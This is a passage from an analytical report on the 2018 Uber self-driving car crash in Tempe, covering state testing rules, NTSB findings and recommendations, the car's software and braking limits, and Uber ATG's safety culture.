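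The department had no process for checking these statements. For cars with a person inside, the order required only that companies follow existing laws and regulations. Uber always had at least one operator in its cars, so it didn't have to submit anything.

The order required more paperwork for tests with no one in the car, which makes sense if a person in the driver's seat is a reliable safeguard. Vasquez met the order's condition simply by being in the car, so Uber avoided the extra paperwork even though she was alone and unsupervised.

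After the crash, Ducey suspended Uber's testing but did not change the rules. In October 2018 he signed a third order, which set up an Institute of Automated Mobility to do research and help develop policy recommendations. In November 2019 the NTSB found that other companies could still test in Arizona exactly as Uber had.

### California and Pennsylvania

California had required testing permits since 2014. The state reviewed each application and could ask for more documents before approving it. By January 2019 it had approved 62 permits for testing with an operator in the car and one for testing without an operator.

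Before the crash, Pennsylvania was in much the same position as Arizona. Uber was testing in Pittsburgh, but the state had no guidance for such tests. It published guidance in July 2018, and members of the task force that wrote it told the NTSB that the Tempe crash and Uber's way of testing had significantly influenced them.

The table compares the three states' rules for cars with an operator inside, as the NTSB described them in 2019.

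| | Arizona | California | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before testing | None | Compulsory permit | Voluntary permit |
| Earlier testing off public roads | Not required | Required | Required for a permit |
| Operators | No special conditions | Special training and active monitoring | Training, active monitoring, and measures against fatigue and inattention |
| Second operator | Not required | Not required | Required above 25 mph, unless a lone operator has enhanced training |
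| Regular reports | None | Crashes, and disengagements once a year | Not among the conditions the NTSB listed |
| Fares during tests | Allowed | Banned | Banned for permit holders |

California's rules might not have prevented the Tempe crash. They would have stopped Uber from charging for the rides it gave in Tempe until November 2017, but they would have let it cut its crews to one person. They required an operator to monitor the car actively, but Uber's own rules already required this, and the company had difficulty getting operators to do it.

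Pennsylvania's guidance addresses what went wrong more directly. Uber ran its cars in Tempe at up to 45 mph, so under this guidance it would have needed a second operator or an enhanced training plan. Uber could have chosen the training plan, and it might have persuaded the state that the retraining it had already given operators to work alone was enough, but it would have had to explain the plan to someone outside the company.

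Companies took the voluntary scheme seriously. All six developers testing in Pennsylvania applied for permits, and the state asked each for more information before approving it. All six used two operators, though the guidance allowed one. The scheme may not have caused this caution, since no company would have wanted to defend using only one operator after Herzberg's death.

### The case for light rules

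Arizona's officials presented light regulation mainly as a way to attract companies, as in the transport department's 2016 statement about Uber's arrival.

The second order also implies that a test car with a driver needs no safety rules beyond the traffic laws that apply to any other car. Relying on those laws works reasonably well for an ordinary motorist, who has an obvious reason to watch the road, but less well for someone whose car drives itself for half an hour at a time.

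The NTSB listed "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing" by Arizona's transport department among the factors that contributed to the crash. Board member Jennifer Homendy described "a major failing on the federal government's part — and the state of Arizona", as quoted in FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*.

The claim that weak oversight contributed to the crash implies that stronger oversight might have prevented it, and there is little evidence for that. The NTSB acknowledged that no comprehensive study had measured whether state rules make testing safer, and that California's and Pennsylvania's rules were not necessarily the best. It also noted the criticism that California's disengagement reports could encourage companies to take more risks. The case against Arizona is still fairly strong because the state had no way of learning how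 Uber planned to keep its operators attentive.

### Would a duty to report have helped?

Requiring Uber to report interventions probably wouldn't have made any difference by itself. Arizona already had Uber's rate for early 2017 from a Recode news story and did nothing with it. An official report might have been harder to ignore, but the rate would still have been difficult to interpret.

On California's reporting schedule, Arizona would have received Uber's 2017 figures just a few weeks before the crash. The figures would have covered only a month or two of driving with single operators, and they would not have shown who was in the car.

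A requirement to report crashes might even have made Uber look better, because in most of the crashes it recorded, another vehicle hit the test car.

Near misses would have been more revealing, but a state office with no process for checking a written statement could not have investigated them all. At the rate in Miller's email, Uber alone would have had at least 2,100 in February 2018. By comparison, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal safety standards for vehicles, received reports of 517 crashes involving automated driving systems from the whole country between June and December 2025.

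A narrower rule, such as one requiring Uber to report every time a car left the road, might have worked. The state would then have heard about any incident like the one in which a car drove along a Pittsburgh sidewalk, and an official wouldn't have needed statistics to see that it was serious. Brooks (2026), a witness at a House hearing, discussed a bill that would limit federal reporting to crashes. He argued that regulators could use disengagements and other incidents short of a crash to prevent tragedies.

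Reports can lead to action when an agency has the staff and power to follow them up. In 2018 NHTSA had no crash-reporting rule for automated vehicles and learned of crashes from the press, the police or the companies themselves, but it has since ordered companies to report them. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), its follow-up with companies contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026. Seven recalls is a small number given that NHTSA received about 1,300 crash reports in the first half of that period alone, including those on driver-assistance systems. Arizona never requested such reports, so it could not have used them to obtain any recalls.

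Arizona would have gained more from a permit with conditions. California could act quickly in 2016 because Uber had broken a clear rule. If Arizona's permit had required two operators in each car, Uber would have had to ask before removing one, and the state would have had a simple reason to refuse the request or suspend the permit.

### What the NTSB recommended

The NTSB's final report included five recommendations to governments and to the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), which represents state and local officials and writes model rules for them.

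| Number | Recipient | Recommendation | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-19-47 | NHTSA | Require companies that test, or intend to test, on public roads to submit a safety report | Probably open; NHTSA declined in 2020 |
| H-19-48 | NHTSA | Evaluate these reports, including how companies monitor operators' attention | Probably open; NHTSA declined in 2020 |
| H-19-49 | Arizona | Require applications with a plan for managing the risk of crashes and inattentive operators | Probably open |
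| H-19-50 | Arizona | Have a group of experts evaluate applications before the state grants a permit | Probably open |
| H-19-51 | AAMVA | Tell states about the crash and encourage them to adopt both measures recommended to Arizona | Closed on 15 December 2020 |

NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* gives a closing date for the AAMVA recommendation but for none of the other four. NHTSA also lists the two addressed to it as open. Both lists may be out of date, because they still include an older recommendation, on what data automated vehicles should record, which the NTSB closed in 2026 as "Unacceptable Action/Superseded". As that label shows, the NTSB can close a recommendation that the recipient hasn't followed.

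The federal recommendations were meant to fill a gap in responsibility. NHTSA traditionally regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers, but in a test car the software and the operator share the driving. NHTSA had dealt with this through voluntary guidance, which encouraged companies to describe their approach to 12 areas of safety, but it didn't evaluate the reports they sent. By November 2019 it had received 16 reports, while 62 companies held testing permits in California alone. The guidance only encouraged companies "to consider whether it is reasonable and appropriate" to monitor drivers' attention.

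In its reply to the NTSB, NHTSA (2020) declined to make the reports compulsory. It knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate such information, and it considered voluntary disclosure "the best and quickest way" to promote transparency and safety. It promised to revisit the recommendations once there was more agreement, and asked the NTSB to class its response as acceptable.

NHTSA had a point about the software, since even the NTSB accepted that it would be difficult to devise a standard measure of how well a car perceives its surroundings. But regulators don't need such a measure to ask a company how often it checks its operators' video, or what it will do if an operator stops watching the road. Pennsylvania was already asking developers about operator inattention when NHTSA wrote its reply.

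### Safety plans before testing in 2026

At the end of July 2026, federal rules still did not require a company to submit a safety plan before testing on public roads, judging by NHTSA's summary of its work. The crash-reporting order applies only after a crash. NHTSA reviews cars that don't meet its vehicle standards, such as some without a steering wheel, before exempting them. Uber's Volvos met those standards even with the self-driving equipment fitted, so they would not have needed that review.

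NHTSA began work on performance requirements for automated driving systems in March 2026. In June the United States voted for a global regulation under the United Nations. The draft of that regulation would require manufacturers to submit a safety case and run a safety management system. NHTSA has not yet turned either into a binding American rule.

The SELF DRIVE Act, one of two bills Congress was considering, would bar manufacturers from selling an automated driving system, or introducing one into interstate commerce, without a safety case. According to The Trucker, they would have to submit the safety case to the government only "upon request". Smart Cities Dive reported a law firm's analysis that manufacturers could certify their own safety cases under the January draft. The wording quoted by The Trucker leaves some doubt about whether the ban would cover a company that only tests its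 own cars.

The other bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would have the Department of Transportation write a standard based on safety cases, but only for commercial vehicles such as trucks and buses. A House committee had approved the bill by 62 votes to 2, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). Despite the paper's title, the full House had not yet voted. The committee responsible for the SELF DRIVE Act had not reached agreement by mid-June.

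In November 2019, 20 months after Herzberg's death, Arizona did not require a safety plan. The NTSB's two recommendations to the state still have no closing date, which suggests that Arizona has not carried them out. This is weak evidence, because the NTSB's list is not fully up to date and Arizona could have changed its rules in another way.

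## Known software limits and the last six seconds

Uber ATG's software did not account for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk, and if it recognised the danger late, it left hard braking to the operator. If Arizona had asked for a safety plan, the company would have had to explain how its cars handled such crossings. Data from Vasquez's car show the effect of these limits over the last 5.6 seconds of the drive.

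### The record

The ADS logged how it classified Herzberg, the path it predicted for her and the car's speed. The table below follows the reconstruction in the NTSB's final report, which gives the car's distance from the point of impact at 5.6 and 3.9 seconds before impact. The other distances are estimates from the car's speed. The last column shows roughly how hard the car needed to brake, at a steady rate from each moment, to stop before reaching her.

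| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Distance (feet) | Braking needed to stop (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | 350 | 1.8 |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary | 324 | 2.0 |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | 263 | 2.5 |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane | 243 | 2.7 |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the left lane or stationary | 236 to 170 | 2.8 to 3.9 |
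| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | 163 | 4.0 |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | 157 | 4.2 |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way | 92 | 6.8 |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way | 73 | 8.4 |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way | 12 | Impossible |
| 0 | 39.0 | | | | |

The ADS could brake at no more than 7 m/s², which takes nearly 16 mph off a car's speed every second. Police found that the Volvo could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. For most of the 5.6 seconds before impact, the car could have stopped quite gently. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it needed less than 40% of the braking that the ADS was allowed to use.

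Radar detected Herzberg when she was about 10 feet from the kerb of the central median. The lidar, which had a range of just over 328 feet, detected her at about 324 feet. Darkness made little difference to either sensor, because both send out their own signals.

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software did not predict that the pedestrian would be in the car's path, so it did not brake for her. The car slowed slightly during that time for a right turn at the next junction.

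### Labels and predicted paths

The ADS predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions. It also gave some objects a "goal", such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane. It gave an object labelled "other" no goal, treated it as stationary, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way. It also gave no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

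The software discarded an object's earlier positions every time the object's label changed, although those positions could have corrected a wrong guess about where it was going. Herzberg's label changed at least seven times, and after each change the ADS treated her as a new object with no record of having moved.

She was walking across the road at a steady pace. She was about 10 feet from the median kerb 5.6 seconds before impact. At 3.9 seconds, she had just entered the left through lane, about 20 feet from the kerb. That is roughly 4 mph, a brisk walk. Continuing in a straight line at that speed for another 3.9 seconds would have put her in the right-hand lane, where the car hit her.

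Keeping Herzberg's earlier positions might not have been enough on its own. By 3.9 seconds before impact, the software had classified her as a vehicle for 0.3 seconds, so it had a short history of her movement. It still predicted that she would travel up the left lane, because that was its default prediction for vehicles. She had moved less than two feet sideways in those 0.3 seconds.

Several news reports described the flaw as more basic. Streetsblog USA's *Uber’s Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019) reported that Uber had not programmed the car to identify pedestrians outside a crosswalk, and IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* made the same claim. A passage in the NTSB's final report encouraged this reading by saying that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk.

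But the same report says elsewhere that the ADS could identify pedestrians and didn't give them a goal of jaywalking. It adds that the software might predict a mid-block crossing from a person's observed speed, as long as it kept labelling them a pedestrian. That method would have been pointless if the software could recognise pedestrians only at crosswalks. The more detailed account is therefore probably right, and a steady "pedestrian" label might have been enough to save her. The NTSB doesn't explain why the software never produced one. The unusual outline of a person seen from the side with a bicycle next to her may have contributed.

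At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software again labelled Herzberg "other" and so treated her as stationary. She was now partly in the car's lane, and the ADS planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking. Within 0.3 seconds she had moved almost two feet further into the lane, and the ADS could no longer do so.

### One second without braking

The ADS registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber ATG defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to rise from zero to 7 m/s².

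The car then began *action suppression*, a one-second delay during which the ADS held back its planned braking. The delay gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and look for another path, and gave the operator time to take over. The NTSB's account is clear that the car did not alert Vasquez that the delay had begun, although IEEE Spectrum reported that it did.

Uber ATG told investigators that it was worried about false alarms, in which the software mistakes a harmless object for a hazard and could make the car manoeuvre violently for no reason. According to KQED's *Safety Agency*, the NTSB's preliminary report in May 2018 gave the purpose as reducing "the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". Another vehicle can easily run into the back of a car that brakes hard unnecessarily.

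If the hazard was still there after one second and the ADS could avoid the collision within its limits, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. If it couldn't avoid the collision, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

Together, these rules meant that the car would rarely brake hard in an emergency. Suppose the car needs to brake at 8 m/s² to avoid a large box lying in the road. That is above the limit, so the ADS waits for a second. By then the car is closer and needs to brake even harder, so it still can't avoid the collision within the limits and only slows gradually. The car could brake hard after the delay only if something had changed, for instance if the obstacle had moved or the software had found a way around it.

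The risk of false alarms is a decent reason for the one-second delay, but a poor one for not braking to reduce the severity of a crash. The ADS had just used that second to check whether the hazard was real. If it still detected a collision it couldn't avoid, a false alarm was less likely than before, and braking hard was more urgent.

In Tempe the delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact, with the car about 12 feet from Herzberg. The ADS sounded its alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The data don't show whether the slowdown began before Vasquez turned the steering wheel and switched the system off. She had already looked up when the alert sounded. She braked 0.7 seconds after the car hit Herzberg.

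Braking hard 1.2 seconds before impact would have helped, but how much depends on which of Uber ATG's limits stayed in place. If the ADS had started braking at once but kept to its limits on deceleration and on how fast braking could build up, the car would have hit the pedestrian at roughly 30 to 35 mph, because its braking would still have been building up. If the ADS had applied 7 m/s² immediately, the car would have hit her at about 17 mph. Stopping in time would have required the full 9 m/s² with no delay, and real brakes take a moment to act. The limit on how fast braking could build up therefore mattered a good deal, although press coverage concentrated on the one-second delay. Uber ATG later raised that limit to 20 m/s³.

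Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, made a similar estimate from the preliminary report, which put the emergency at 1.3 seconds before impact. *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop*, from the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, quotes him as calculating that the car could have slowed from 43 to 24 mph, which would have given Herzberg a better chance of surviving. His estimate is probably too cautious, because it allows for only 1.3 seconds of braking, and a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance. At the braking rate his figures imply, the car would have reached her about half a second later, at around 16 mph. She would also have walked about three feet further by then.

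### Volvo's disabled brakes

The XC90 came from the factory with City Safety, which could warn the driver of a collision with a vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist or large animal and brake by itself if the driver did nothing. It worked whenever a person was driving but switched off automatically when the operator turned on the ADS. Volvo had given Uber ATG the access it needed to set the cars up this way.

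Uber ATG and Volvo gave two reasons for disabling Volvo's collision-avoidance system while Uber's automated driving system (ADS) was in control. Uber ATG's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way of prioritising one system's commands if both told it to brake. Accounts of the crash often confuse these reasons with Uber's separate concern that emergency braking by the ADS could make the car behave erratically.

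Both technical problems were real, but Uber ATG could solve them. By the time it resumed road tests in December 2018, it had moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command took priority. The NTSB criticised Uber ATG for disabling Volvo's City Safety system without fully replacing its functions, but did not object to the switch-off as such. The ADS could not brake as hard as City Safety, and it would not brake hard to lessen an unavoidable crash.

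Volvo later simulated what City Safety would have done. It modelled 20 versions of Herzberg's walk, with slightly different speeds and angles based on the video from the car. In each version the system detected her as a collision risk at 164 feet. It would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. With no response from the driver, the car missed her in 17 of the 20, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

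Volvo's results are probably close to a best case. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. It also had an interest in showing that its brakes worked. The car was at the edge of City Safety's range, because the system could avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians at up to 43 mph and the car was doing between 43 and 44 mph when the braking would have begun. The NTSB gives the system's maximum speed reduction as 28 mph for a pedestrian and 30 mph for a cyclist. From 43 mph, that would leave an impact at 13 mph or more, which is hard to reconcile with Volvo's figure of less than 10 mph.

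Physical tests support the general result, though. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the same speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, had tested a Volvo S90 with the same generation of equipment and found it could avoid an adult crossing its path at up to 37 mph. The NTSB concluded that City Safety might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

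*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) goes further, stating that the NTSB found the system would likely have prevented the crash. It also reports that Vasquez believed an automatic braking system was running, although Uber had disabled it. If so, that would help explain why she felt able to look away. But operators learned about the limits of the ADS in their second week of training, and the NTSB concluded that Vasquez understood how it worked. It is less clear whether her training covered City Safety.

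The warning at 2.5 seconds before impact might have helped even without automatic braking. The car was then about 157 feet from Herzberg and needed about 72 feet to stop. Vasquez would have had about 1.3 seconds to look up and brake hard, which is tight but possible, instead of the 0.2 seconds the ADS gave her.

### Two to four seconds

According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to avoid hitting her. The range depends on when the driver would have seen her. At 5.6 seconds before impact, nothing blocked the view from the driver's seat, but the car was finishing a long bend and had not yet come out from under a motorway bridge. Drivers in a bend tend to watch their own lane, so even an attentive one might have missed her. By 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was on the straight and she was in the next lane, where an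 attentive driver would normally have been looking.

The NTSB calculated that a driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of entering the straight, or within 3.5 seconds of the ADS first detecting Herzberg. These figures seem to come from subtracting the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time left before impact. That method understates how long the driver had, because a braking car covers much less ground in 2.1 seconds than one still travelling at 44 mph. Since the Volvo could stop in about 70 feet, a driver who saw Herzberg from 243 feet could have waited about 2.7 seconds before braking, and one who saw her from 350 feet about 4.3 seconds.

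The forward-facing video made the crash look less avoidable than it was, because Herzberg appears in it only about two seconds before impact. NTSB investigators who visited at the same time of night could see much better than the video suggests. Five of the six nearby street lights were working when police arrived. Four nights after the crash, a police officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a colleague in dark clothes, holding a bicycle, from 637 feet away. The test shows that a person was visible at that distance, but not when an ordinary driver would have noticed one, because the officer was driving slowly and knew where to look.

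An operator in a self-driving car may also react more slowly than someone who is already driving. Green's website Visual Expert criticises the police for ignoring research showing that people who supervise automated cars perform much worse than ordinary drivers.

That research is a good reason not to treat the 2 to 4 seconds as a measure of what Uber ATG could have expected from its operators. An operator has to notice the hazard, realise that the car won't respond to it, and then take over. The second step is the hardest if the car usually stops for hazards. Vasquez didn't reach that step in Tempe because she was looking down from about six seconds before impact until one second before it.

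Another article on Visual Expert faults the ADS for not asking the operator to take over early enough. An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have achieved little, since Vasquez looked up almost immediately afterwards. A useful alert would have had to come earlier, while the ADS was still predicting that nothing would get in the car's way. The ADS could have treated the changing labels as a reason to slow down or sound a warning, because they showed that there was a large object in the road that it couldn't reliably identify. But immature software probably relabels objects all the time, and operators soon start to ignore an alarm that goes off every few minutes.

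### Uber's replay

At the NTSB's request, Uber ATG simulated how its September 2018 software would have handled the crash, using the sensor data from that night. That version kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed and could predict that pedestrians would cross mid-block.

Uber ATG reported that the new version correctly labelled Herzberg a pedestrian at about 290 feet, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact. The software predicted that she would cross in front of the car and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact, which prevented the crash.

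This is good evidence that the car's sensors had collected enough information to save her. Volvo had to assume ideal sensors, but Uber ATG used what its sensors had recorded, so the fault was in the software. The emergency rules would not have mattered if the software had predicted her path correctly, because a car that starts braking 4 seconds before impact can stop by decelerating at less than 3 m/s², well within both limits.

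The result is much weaker evidence of how safe the new software was in general. Uber ATG ran the test itself, six months later, on the crash that its engineers had most reason to study. The September version also included other changes, so the simulation can't show which change made the difference.

### What Uber ATG knew

Uber ATG knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks. In the second week of training, instructors on a closed course used motorised dummies to teach operators to scan for jaywalkers. Operators also encountered jaywalkers on the road, "routinely" according to one passage in the NTSB's final report and "occasionally" according to another.

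It was also unsurprising for a pedestrian to cross where Herzberg died. A brick pattern in the median looked like a footpath, and four signs there told people to use the crosswalk. A city doesn't usually put up such signs unless it expects people to cross. But the ten-year crash history for that stretch of road listed no pedestrian deaths or injuries, so nothing marked it as especially dangerous.

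The company therefore trained its operators for a situation that its software did not allow for. This is defensible if someone is reliably watching the road, because a developer can't fix every fault before testing. The NTSB accepted that an unfinished system would have limitations, but it criticised Uber ATG for not managing this one with enough other safeguards.

Employees knew the problem went beyond jaywalkers. All seven current and former employees who spoke anonymously to Business Insider said engineers knew the software had trouble recognising many kinds of object, including pedestrians, or predicting their paths. Two confirmed that the car didn't always detect things within a couple of metres. One developer had worried that it could kill a toddler in a car park. Every week, the leaders of the software teams heard about hundreds of problems, large and small.

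Several employees said that the car sometimes mistook the shadows of tree branches for solid objects and stopped. Uber denied this, saying that the car stopped only for actual branches in the road. If the employees are right, these false stops help explain why engineers were so reluctant to let the car brake hard on its own.

In November 2017, several engineers announced that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency, according to emails that Business Insider saw. They argued that sudden manoeuvres were dangerous if the operator didn't take over in time and other drivers weren't paying attention, so "it is better to suppress plans with emergency actions in online operation". A few weeks later they restored some of the car's ability to swerve, but not its ability to brake hard.

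Whether this was a good trade-off depends on how often operators fail to react. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software raises 100 false alarms for every real emergency, and that one in 100 unnecessary hard stops gets the car hit from behind. Letting the software brake hard would then cause about one rear-end collision per real emergency. If operators miss one real emergency in 10,000, that is a bad choice, because it would cause 10,000 rear-end collisions for each missed emergency in which the car might save someone. If they miss one in ten, it would cause only ten, most of them probably minor.

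Uber ATG rarely checked its operators' video, so it had little idea how often they would miss an emergency. The engineers' email came only a month after Uber switched to one operator per car. Together, the changes left hard braking to a single person, though each may have seemed reasonable to the people who made it. One engineer told Business Insider that teams in the division often didn't know when another team had disabled a feature.

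### The chief executive's ride

Some employees suspected another motive for the braking rules. Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's new chief executive, was due to visit the Arizona operation in April 2018. Unnamed people told The New York Times, in a passage quoted by Boing Boing, that he had considered closing the self-driving division and that the Arizona team wanted to take him on a ride in which nobody had to intervene. Khosrowshahi cancelled the visit after the crash, though Uber maintained that the crash was not the reason (Fortune, 2018).

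Staff called the planned trip "Dara's ride". Sources told Business Insider that managers were anxious to impress him, and that the braking changes may have been partly meant to give him a smoother trip. Two days before the engineers' email, the product team asked for no more than one "bad experience" per ride.

This account has problems, although the timing is suggestive. The engineers gave safety as their reason, and they may have been working on the change already, since two days is a short time to plan it. Also, the one-bad-experience target was for a public demonstration at the end of 2018, not for Khosrowshahi's ride in April. Brad Templeton's *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* treats the two as the same event, which makes the connection look stronger than it was.

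Business Insider's sources disagreed. Some thought managers were trying to make the car look more advanced than it was, while others blamed the mistakes on poor communication. *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, a shorter Business Insider article by Matousek and Bort, is less careful than the full investigation. Citing employees and documents, it states that a desire to impress Khosrowshahi partly motivated the decision to turn off emergency braking, whereas the full investigation said only that it "may have" done so.

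In May 2018 The Information reported that Uber had traced the crash to software that decided which objects the car could safely ignore, such as plastic bags. Executives believed that engineers had reduced its response to objects in the road too much, according to Fox Business' *Uber self-driving car accident caused by software flaw*. The Information's sources were two unnamed people briefed on the matter, according to Jalopnik's *Uber Self-Driving Car 'Detected' Pedestrian Killed In Crash*.

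The NTSB's data only partly support the leaked account. Uber ATG had made the car slow to react because of false alarms, but that affected only the last 1.2 seconds. Before then, nothing in the published record shows the software classifying Herzberg as something harmless, like a plastic bag. It labelled her a vehicle or a bicycle for much of the time and predicted the wrong path. The leak came out more than a year before the NTSB released its data, so the two sources may have passed on an early theory or a simplified version of the action suppression rule.

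Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'* reports that Khosrowshahi answered questions about the outlet's investigation at a staff meeting and admitted several times that "we have screwed up". He was admitting the company's share of the blame for the crash, not explaining why engineers had restricted the brakes. The NTSB confirmed the restriction and recorded false alarms as Uber ATG's reason for the one-second delay. The claim that managers also wanted to please their chief executive still depends on anonymous employees and on emails that, as quoted, don't mention him.

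## What investigators found and what happened afterwards

The NTSB adopted its final report in November 2019, 20 months after the crash. By then Uber had returned to public roads with a far more cautious test programme, and a prosecutor had cleared the company of criminal liability.

### The probable cause

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the ADS because her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It also listed three contributing failures by Uber ATG, which had inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, supervised its operators ineffectively and lacked adequate ways of dealing with automation complacency. The board called all three "a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". The other contributing factors were Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired.

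The evidence on Herzberg's impairment is less firm than that wording suggests. Tests found methamphetamine in her blood at a level that the NTSB said strongly indicates impairment. But investigators couldn't tell whether she had failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to brake for her. In its findings the board wrote only that her behaviour was "possibly due to" drug use, and acknowledged that people regularly cross streets away from crosswalks, impaired or not.

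The NTSB's evidence also doesn't show that Vasquez's distraction mattered more than Uber ATG's decisions. An attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash. Volvo's simulations suggest that its factory-fitted automatic braking probably would have too, but Uber ATG had set the cars up to switch it off. The distinction between a "probable cause" and a "contributing factor" therefore partly reflects which failure came last.

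The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, placed more emphasis on the company's role. SiliconANGLE (2019) quotes him calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority. He described the behaviour of both the software and the operator as symptoms of a deeper problem.

### Four parts of a safety management system

A *safety culture* is the set of shared values, attitudes and skills that shape how an organisation handles risk. Investigators usually infer a bad culture from the same failures they want to explain, so the term explains little on its own. The NTSB made its finding more concrete by comparing Uber ATG with a *safety management system* (SMS), a formal, company-wide way of managing risk that is common in aviation. The board found gaps at Uber ATG in all four parts of an SMS.

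| Part of an SMS | Its purpose | Main gaps at Uber ATG |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Sets out methods, processes and who is responsible for what | No safety plan or operational safety division; sporadic drug testing |
| Safety risk management | Decides when the organisation needs new safeguards or must change existing ones | Too few safeguards to make up for the software's known limits |
| Safety assurance | Checks whether safeguards work and looks for new risks | Rare checks of operators' video |
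| Safety promotion | Uses training and communication to build good habits | Operators did not individually sign the phone and disciplinary rules; supervisors applied some policies inconsistently |

Uber had a safety team for its ride-hailing business, and Uber ATG had a technical team that worked on system safety, according to the NTSB's working paper on the company's operations. But nobody had the sole job of assessing the risks of testing on public roads. That task went to the head of operations, who had no experience in safety management. This was a poor arrangement because the person in charge of the tests also had to judge when they were too dangerous.

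Uber acknowledged that it had no formal safety plan, but argued that its policies, procedures and engineering practices together amounted to one, according to a news report copied on techyes (2019). This defence is weaker because no one had checked that they fitted together. Uber ATG had switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, delayed the ADS's own emergency braking and removed the second operator. All three decisions made the remaining operator more important. Listing the safeguards in one place would have made that obvious, along with how rarely anyone checked what the operator was doing.

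In 2017, the year before the crash, Uber ATG asked the research organisation RAND to help develop a safety framework for automated vehicles, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Uber Releases VSSA Including Need for “Tractable, Credible” Safety Metrics*. This is some evidence that the division cared about safety, but research on how to define and measure safety could not replace someone in Tempe whose job was to watch the videos.

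Uber relied on company-wide values such as "do the right thing" instead of a safety plan, as Fortune (2019) pointed out. The NTSB's working paper lists eight of these "norms", and none of them mentions safety. One of them, "We make bold bets. Sometimes we fail, but failure makes us smarter", is better suited to designing an app than to testing cars around pedestrians.

Drug testing is the NTSB's clearest example of a rule that Uber ATG had written down but did not follow. Its policy required tests before employment, at random, on reasonable suspicion and after accidents. In practice, the only people it had tested before employment had started by May 2017. Vasquez joined that June, and Uber ATG never tested her. Her supervisor arrived immediately after the crash but didn't ask her to take a test then either. (IEEE Spectrum reported that Uber had never carried out any drug checks, which conflicts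 with the NTSB's account of the earlier recruits.)

This lapse probably had nothing to do with Herzberg's death. A police specialist examined Vasquez at the scene and found no grounds for a drug or alcohol test, and the NTSB ruled out impairment as a factor. The missing signatures probably made no difference either, because Vasquez had signed a general agreement to follow the driver policies and her trainers had covered the phone rule in her first week. These gaps are evidence of how the division was run, but the rare video checks and the missing safeguards bore directly on the crash.

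A working safety management system (SMS) would have required Uber ATG to assess the risk of using one operator per car before making the change, and then to check how operators were coping. Those checks could have exposed the problem during the five months in which operators worked alone. An SMS would not necessarily have prevented the crash, because a company can complete a risk assessment and still make a bad decision, and a busy supervisor can neglect a video check that the manual requires.

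### What the final report leaves out

Neither the NTSB's final report nor the working paper on Uber ATG's operations includes Miller's email or any figure for miles per intervention. Investigators may still have known about them. The public docket, the evidence the NTSB released, also includes interviews and other working papers, and Efrati had published the email 11 months before the board adopted its report.

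The NTSB may have had good reasons for leaving out the internal warnings and intervention rates. It was trying to establish why the car hit Herzberg, and an internal email does not help to reconstruct the last six seconds before the crash. Intervention rates would have been hard to use without knowing what Uber had counted.

The board found that Uber ATG "did not adequately recognize the risk of automation complacency", but it did not examine what staff had told senior managers about the operators. It also reported the 37 crashes and incidents in Uber's records without addressing Miller's claim that a car came back damaged nearly every other day. The final report shows that Uber ATG managed risk badly, but does not mention that a manager there had complained about this to the head of the division five days before the crash.

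### "Predictable and avoidable"

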